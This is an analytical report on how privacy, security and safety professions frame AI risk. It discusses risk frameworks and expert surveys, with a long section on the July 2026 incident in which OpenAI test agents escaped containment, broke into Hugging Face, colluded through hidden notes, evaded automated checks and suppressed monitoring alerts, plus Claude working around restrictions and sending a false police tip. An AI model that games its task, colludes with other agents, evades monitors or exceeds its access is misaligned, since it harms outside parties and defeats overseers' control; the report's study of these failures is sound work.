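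The gradual loss of human influence is hard to address in a profession that looks for accidents. None of OpenAI's four kinds of risk clearly covers it, and it may never cause 50 deaths in one incident. But STPA lets analysts choose which losses to prevent, and the clinical safety officer could list "the hospital can no longer book appointments without the agent" as one of them. The officer could then have the hospital switch the agent off for one day every few months and count how many appointments staff book. If the number fell each time, the hospital would have a measure of its growing dependence and could retrain its staff before they became unable to work without the agent.

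## Joint frameworks and what surveys show about expert disagreement, 2023 to 2026

A clinical safety officer who wants a reliable off switch needs security staff to protect it, and a data protection officer needs a clinician to judge which wrong messages could kill a patient. Since 2023, several organisations and research groups have tried to combine the professions' concerns in one framework. Surveys from the same years give some idea of how much AI experts disagree.

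### Five ways of joining the framings

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table lists both alongside two academic proposals and Cisco's framework.

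| Framework | What it joins | What it keeps apart | Where privacy goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | All AI risks, in one management process | Safe, secure and privacy-enhanced, as separate qualities | A quality of its own |
| Qi and colleagues | Safety and security aims, in one risk assessment | Accidents and attacks, which need different methods | Attacks on private data come under security |
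| Lin and colleagues | Safety and security work, from the design stage on | Unintended and deliberate harm | Patients' data come under security |
| *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* | Attacks and harmful content, in one catalogue | Separate lists for the two | Data leaks come under security |
| EU code | Limits on dangerous models and protection against their theft, in one chapter | Transparency and copyright, in chapters of their own | A fundamental right that a developer may have to consider |

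Only NIST puts privacy on an equal footing with security and safety. Its framework lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system and refers organisations to existing practice for the details. Qi and colleagues note that it points safety work towards transport and health care, and security work towards NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework. A hospital could therefore follow the framework even if its privacy, security and safety officers hardly consulted each other. NIST warns that the qualities can conflict, as they do when the hospital's officers disagree about how much of a patient's record the agent should see. It gives no rule for settling such conflicts and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, though it advises stopping development when the risk is unacceptable.

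Qi and colleagues name safety and security separately partly because security can otherwise be overlooked. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a law followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is crude evidence, but they add that none of the five passages dealt with the security of AI.

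They also warn about the opposite bias. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the dangerous messages that the hospital's agent writes by accident, cutting them from about one a day to one every 100 days. An attacker could probably beat the filter within 300 attempts, so a security engineer might dismiss it, and the hospital would miss a cheap and very large gain in safety.

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, which divides privacy problems between the two and leaves some out. They list patient data privacy under security, which is right for a stolen record. A test result sent to the wrong phone number involves no attacker, so it counts as safety under their definitions. A hospital's reuse of appointment records to sell insurance fits neither definition. Lin and colleagues recommend that teams of safety engineers, security experts, ethicists, lawyers and others assess AI,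 but they don't mention privacy professionals.

Their approach is better at exposing conflicts between safety and security. For example, making a model easier to inspect helps engineers find faults, but it can also show attackers its weaknesses.

Cisco goes furthest in merging the two. Its catalogue lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 variations, alongside 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco argues that attackers combine these, for instance by using prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract training data at the same time. The catalogue is less helpful when there is no attacker and nothing offensive in the text. If the hospital's agent postpones an urgent scan by six weeks, the failure is hard to classify. Cisco does include accountability in its definition of security, because agents act with permissions people have given them, and this would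 at least encourage the hospital to record who allowed what.

The EU code comes closest to a common rule for accepting risk. Its Safety and Security chapter covers developers of the most capable models and names four systemic risks, the same ones that OpenAI's framework covers. The developer must state in advance when it would consider each risk acceptable, normally in terms of what the model can do, and must leave a safety margin. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. Like the companies' own thresholds, the code sets no probability. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

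Privacy is not among the four named risks, but a developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and might find a privacy risk there. The omission is fairly reasonable because the GDPR applies to developers anyway, but the resulting deadlines are odd. A developer that signed the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for an infringement of fundamental rights. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches runs separately.

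### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A framework can list every concern without showing which ones people think matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The results came out in June 2026.

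The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

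| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, or mass surveillance |
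| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. This forces comparisons that the professions normally avoid. Losing the records of all 200,000 of the hospital's patients would count as "substantial" harm, and so would a single death from a wrong message about medicines. A safety engineer might object to ranking a leak equal to a death, and a privacy officer might object to rating one misdirected test result as only "minor" when it wrongs the patient. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

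Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, both estimates fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that these percentages should not be added up because the categories overlap.

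### Results for privacy, security and misalignment

The study defines **misalignment** as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic measures. The definition mentions reward hacking, misgeneralised goals, deception and power-seeking, so a single rating covers most of the five alignment concerns. The experts disagreed sharply in their comments. Some thought that deceptive abilities were already well demonstrated and that nobody had a theory for controlling them, while others denied that AI has goals of its own.

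Loss of privacy was not among the five most severe risks. With pragmatic measures, its chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%. One expert expected frequent leaks at the "substantial" level but thought a catastrophe would be rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time.

**Security.** The figure for attacks on AI systems was also between 5% and 10% with pragmatic measures. The study counts the use of AI to attack other systems separately, under "weapons and cyberattacks", one of the two risks with the highest figures. Chief information security officers have to defend against both, so the row on AI security covers only part of their job.

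These figures can't show whether profession affects judgment, because the experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. If misalignment received higher ratings than privacy, for example, it might be more dangerous, or the people who study it might be more pessimistic. The study recorded what kind of organisation the experts worked for (45% of those who answered worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies) but not whether they were privacy officers, security staff or safety engineers.

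The groups also overlapped, since the experts claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 areas on average. The data are public, so researchers could check how experts who rated both privacy and misalignment compared the two. That would control for differences between raters, but it would not show what experts who know only privacy think about misalignment.

All the experts answered one question, which asked what three risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth in their answers but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity levels may be easier to imagine for security failures than for gradual social change. If so, the study probably understates the severity of a gradual loss of human influence.

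Other biases may push the figures up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. The answers are also about a year old. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported them a week after news that an OpenAI model had breached the Hugging Face platform, which the experts could not have known about when they answered.

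### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe tolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They cite guidelines for American dams, and their colleague Neil Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the MIT Sloan release. HSE's limits, however, lead to two different conclusions about whether such a risk is intolerable.

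If the yearly chance *p* is constant, a 10% chance that a disaster kills a million people within five years means that (1 − p)^5 = 0.9, so *p* is about 2.1%. This gives an average of 21,000 deaths a year among some 8.2 billion people, or about 2.5 per million. HSE's limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so each person's risk is well inside the tolerable range. But HSE would not tolerate an accident that kills 50 or more people at one site if its chance were above 1 in 5,000 a year. The disaster is about 100 times as likely as that limit and would kill 20,000 times as many people.

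HSE's limit applies to a single industrial site, which AI is not. But if five developers contributed equally to the risk, each would be responsible for about 0.4% a year, still about 20 times the limit. Even if the risk per person is low enough to be tolerable, it must also be as low as reasonably practicable. At the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001, preventing 21,000 deaths a year is worth £21 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk at that cost would hardly be grossly disproportionate.

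HSE's limit for accidents is hard to apply to the study's 10%, because that figure is the chance of any catastrophe, not only of a million deaths. A loss of $100 billion also counts, as do the other harms at the highest level of the scale. The MIT FutureTech survey asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", without requiring it to happen in one event. When Saeri and colleagues tested the scale, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. A risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any disaster, and HSE's limit has no bearing on a loss of that kind. At least one expert seems to have added up losses in this way, doubting that anyone could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years.

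Still, the conclusion holds even if the experts' estimates are discounted heavily. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year is about a 0.1% chance over five years. The risk would reach that limit if just 1% of the probability that the experts gave to catastrophe was for a disaster with a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of a far worse disaster, with some 800 million deaths, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The top of that range is more than three times HSE's limit, and the bottom is well below it.

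A privacy officer would find the figure of 2.5 in a million irrelevant, because each person has rights that the other 8 billion can't waive. Under regulators' guidance on DPIAs, a threat to life is a high residual risk, so the officer would want to consult the regulator. But a DPIA has to cover a particular use of data by a particular organisation, and no single organisation is responsible for the whole 10%, so the officer could only ask what the hospital's agent adds to it. If nobody can answer, the risk will probably be left out of the assessment.

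A security chief would ask who might cause the disaster and how. The estimate of 2.1% a year for cyberattacks is less stable than a pump's failure rate, because attackers respond to defences, and a new model that writes better exploits could make the estimate obsolete. The chief would probably plan as if the attack were going to happen. However, if the attack would cost the hospital £10 million, the expected loss is £210,000 a year, and the 37% rule from security economics would justify spending less than £80,000. That money could improve the hospital's backups but could not make the disaster noticeably less likely.

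So neither officer can do much about the figure itself. The experts in the study thought the same about users in general. They judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Do experts disagree because of their field?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does compare people by what they work on. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

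| Statement, in short | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic risks of AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that opinions formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The two groups differ far more over whether an off switch will work than over whether researchers should care about catastrophe.

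The respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew nothing about it. The paper's summary states that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

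Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It might, but worry about AI could also lead people to learn the concepts, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers had gaps too, and knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning concepts.

The comparison between groups is also weak. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. The gap on the off-switch question is wide enough that it may well be real, but so few people, mostly from one programme, can't establish its size. Field did not survey privacy officers, security staff or safety engineers as separate groups.

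In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 to study collaboration within and between AI safety research and AI ethics research, which deals with present harms such as bias. More than 80% of collaborations were within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. Much of this contact could therefore be lost if a few people moved to other work.

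Co-authorship is a stricter test than citation, because researchers can use papers by people they never work with. The division between safety and ethics also differs from the one between the three professions, whose members mostly don't publish at these conferences. A data protection officer is more likely to learn about deceptive models from a trade association's newsletter than from a research paper, and counting co-authors doesn't measure that.

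## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as breach, data protection matter and accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. Each of the three professions had a name for part of what happened, but none had a category that covered all of it.

### From test to break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Fortune (2026) reported that the models ran without the guardrails that might normally limit cyberattacks. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet. They guessed correctly that Hugging Face held solutions to the test and, without being told to target the company, broke into its systems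 to get them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it announced on 16 July that it had stopped the intrusion earlier that week, and that an autonomous AI system it couldn't identify had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the system was its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traced the behaviour to May. Many copies of the models had been running as separate agents, and some had started leaving notes for one another in shared internal software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports a June alert that OpenAI staff had looked into.

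| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
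| 11 July | The agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, was also involved, and its involvement later mattered to lawyers.

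### A breach without a thief

Hugging Face responded as it would have to an attack by a criminal gang. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It could do all this without knowing the attacker's motive, which is a strength of the security profession's approach.

The agents' motive matters for planning. They were looking for test answers, so the incident may not have been a security problem under Lin and colleagues' intent criterion. Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of unauthorised use fits better because it doesn't depend on motive.

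Schneier's advice to compare an attack's cost with the value of the asset fits this incident badly, because a security chief who ranked threats by what an attacker stood to gain would have put it near the bottom. The answers to a hacking test are worth almost nothing to a thief, and they were worth little even to the agents, most of which had already found the right answer by cheating. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read about the public version of the test and believed they also had to show that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so continuing the attack could not improve their score.

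The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 27 July, was written for security chiefs at organisations that run AI agents, and hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it. It calls the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

The most specific advice came from Hugging Face, and it concerns a problem that few people had planned for. The company wanted AI to analyse its log of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it, which also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside company. It had also changed its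 alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. (The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend.)

The hospital's chief information security officer should probably take both pieces of advice. If someone attacked the messaging agent, the supplier's model might refuse to help investigate.

### Were personal data affected?

A privacy officer would ask whose data the agents saw, but the companies did not answer this in their statements. By 16 July Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether customer or partner data were affected, and promised to contact anyone whose data were. In August OpenAI confirmed that the agents had obtained "limited private data" and copied some private test material into a public dataset, but it did not specify whether any of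 this described people. It said its own customers' data were unaffected.

The incident probably involved some personal data. The agents used Hugging Face login credentials that they had found exposed on the internet, and OpenAI reported that they had also entered four accounts on four other services. They only read the contents of two of those accounts, but used the other two to relay traffic and store data. Accounts often belong to identifiable people, and data about an identifiable person count as personal data under the GDPR even if they are not embarrassing or valuable.

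None of these statements mentions a data protection regulator. Hugging Face reported to law enforcement, and OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The GDPR requires companies to notify a data protection regulator within 72 hours unless a breach is low-risk, and an outsider can't tell whether anyone assessed that risk. The omission doesn't show that either company broke the rule, because the breach may have been exempt or reported without an announcement.

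It is also unclear who was responsible under the GDPR for the data the agents obtained, because the law was not written for software that plans on its own to take somebody's data. Nobody at OpenAI decided to collect anything from Hugging Face, so the company doesn't clearly fit the definition of a controller, but a regulator might well hold it responsible because it ran the test.

### An accident during testing

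A safety engineer can classify the incident even though no one intended an attack. It was an accident, because a system under test caused a loss that its owner did not want. It has much in common with two earlier accidents.

At Tempe, Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during its tests. OpenAI had likewise left out protections that its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do at their most capable. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI had a sound reason to remove these protections, but it needed to put other safeguards in their place. It already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but did not run those monitors on this evaluation.

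The other parallel is the Therac-25, whose manufacturer fixed a suspected switch and announced that the machine was safer. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the agents' notes and fixed the weaknesses it knew of, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to do the same things. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that fixing a particular weakness is therefore no longer enough, and that what matters is whether a system returns to the same bad state by another route. A safety engineer would give the same reason for studying unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

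OpenAI seems to have had the same problem again. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause was separate from the two-week pause in August. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

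If the 17,000 actions at Hugging Face were spread evenly over two days, the agents took about six a minute. After the incident, OpenAI told staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. At six actions a minute, the agents would take nearly 180 more in those 30 minutes, but only three or four in those 35 seconds. The slowest step is now for a person to decide whether to give the order. In the long term, OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

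### Did the EU's AI Act require a report?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. The answer will affect what companies do after similar incidents.

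One dispute is over which model determines whether the incident had to be reported. Küsters, who works at the Centre for European Policy, points out that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty applies only to providers of models already on the market. The main cause was an unreleased model in an internal test, so he thinks the duty probably doesn't cover the incident. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies in effect that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was available in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

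That seems the most likely position. Sol's agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private data, so OpenAI could hardly treat the released model as uninvolved. If the research model alone had escaped, the legal duty would have been much weaker, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been nearly as great.

The other dispute is about what makes an incident serious. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Stolen test answers do not clearly fit any of these. Leaked personal data might fit the last, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so whether the incident was serious under the Act could depend on the privacy question that neither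 company has publicly answered. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

Küsters contrasts this gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights. The most demanding tests of an AI model take place before its release, so a rule that applies only from release misses the period when developers know least about what the model will do. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their findings, but OpenAI had arranged for them to do so.

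### RubyGems and the German wiki

In another case, involving the online software package registry RubyGems, OpenAI made no formal report. In September 2026 independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") reports that, according to a European Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company but had received no incident report.

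Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether the incident was serious, and the two accounts of what the agents did differ too much to settle that. If OpenAI's account is right, there was little to report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly, as covering only events on the scale of the Hugging Face incident.

In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived but wouldn't say when.

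Outside researchers discovered both cases. A duty to report can't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident, and the hospital's breach reporting has the same weakness.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter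 #115*).

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different legal route and sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

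OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The case is only weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

The nuisance claim is closer to safety engineering than to privacy or security. Bonta doesn't have to find a patient who died or a person whose data leaked if he can persuade the court that the way OpenAI works is itself a danger to the public. The claim resembles the mine owner's duty in *Edwards*, but a British court can ask whether a precaution was reasonably practicable, while the California judge will have no established standard for containing an AI model during testing.

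The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, including its October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This could make other developers more reluctant to publish similar information. Safety engineers have long worried about the same effect, since people who expect punishment report fewer accidents.

### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

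On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

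In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anthropic took two months to detect and report the message, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Little in this case would count as a breach. Anyone may fill in a police form, so the model needed no stolen password, and no information leaked. There would be nothing to score under CVSS. A privacy officer would take more interest, because a false tip about a murder could name an innocent person, much as ChatGPT did when it accused a Norwegian father of killing his children. For a safety engineer, the most likely loss is detectives' time spent on a false lead, which the spam filter happened to prevent. Safety engineers call such an event a near miss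 and still investigate it, because another police force may not have the same filter.

### What the cases say about the five alignment concerns

Both cases are evidence about misspecified objectives. OpenAI's account reprints the example of the boat that circled a lagoon for points. The agents were rewarded for finding an answer and had little reason to give up. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes during the intrusion, so the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents with a task they could not do. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop.

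The hospital could create the same conditions without noticing if it told its agent to get every patient to confirm their appointment. Some patients will never answer because they have changed their phone number. An agent that can't give up might search a patient's notes for her daughter's number and send the daughter details of the patient's scan. The hospital should let the agent record "could not reach the patient" and count that as a finished task.

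There is also some evidence of **misgeneralised goals**. OpenAI trains models to work together on shared tasks, and believes this is how agents with separate tasks learned to cooperate in secret. Some agents then put the group's plans ahead of their own tasks. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. A few agents refused to take part.

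The evidence that the agents behaved deceptively under test is mixed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. Many agents also wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing something improper. The agents knew they were in a test and behaved worse because of it, whereas Volkswagen's cars behaved better when tested. A developer who worries only about models behaving well during tests would not have expected this.

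OpenAI treats the incident as a warning about loss of control. People could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening, so human control was delayed more than lost. Claude's habit of working around restrictions is a milder sign of the same problem. Neither case has much bearing on the gradual loss of human influence, although Hugging Face needed AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion.

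### Who would have caught it earlier

Security tools detected the OpenAI agents on 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. The on-call staff looked at the alert and let the test continue. In early July, security staff removed the weaknesses they found, as they normally would, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know what another team had seen in May, so they treated a pattern of behaviour as a technical fault.

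OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. Küsters raises the further problem of false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs a day, of which ten are dangerous, and wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so even if it catches all ten dangerous runs, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Checking every alarm for half an hour would keep more than 60 people busy full time.

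A safety engineer's procedures had the best chance of stopping the agents sooner. They would have required a rule that a test stops when something happens that nobody can explain, and restarts only after someone outside the team has accepted an explanation. OpenAI would not have needed better detection. Applied to the observations of late May, the rule would have given it about six extra weeks. Agents reaching the internet from a test without internet access were reason enough to stop, although this is easy to say in hindsight and a laboratory that stopped for every oddity would get little done. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training are a step toward such a rule.

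Privacy procedures would almost certainly have missed the incident. The test was not meant to use anyone's personal data, so nobody had a reason to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The easiest remedy for Anthropic's false tip comes from security. Under least privilege, a model that only needs to read websites during a test should not be able to submit forms on them, and an ordinary program can block most submissions regardless of why the model attempts them. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access also prevents submissions, but it stops the model from reading live websites too. Neither measure would work for the hospital's agent, which has to send messages to real people to be useful.
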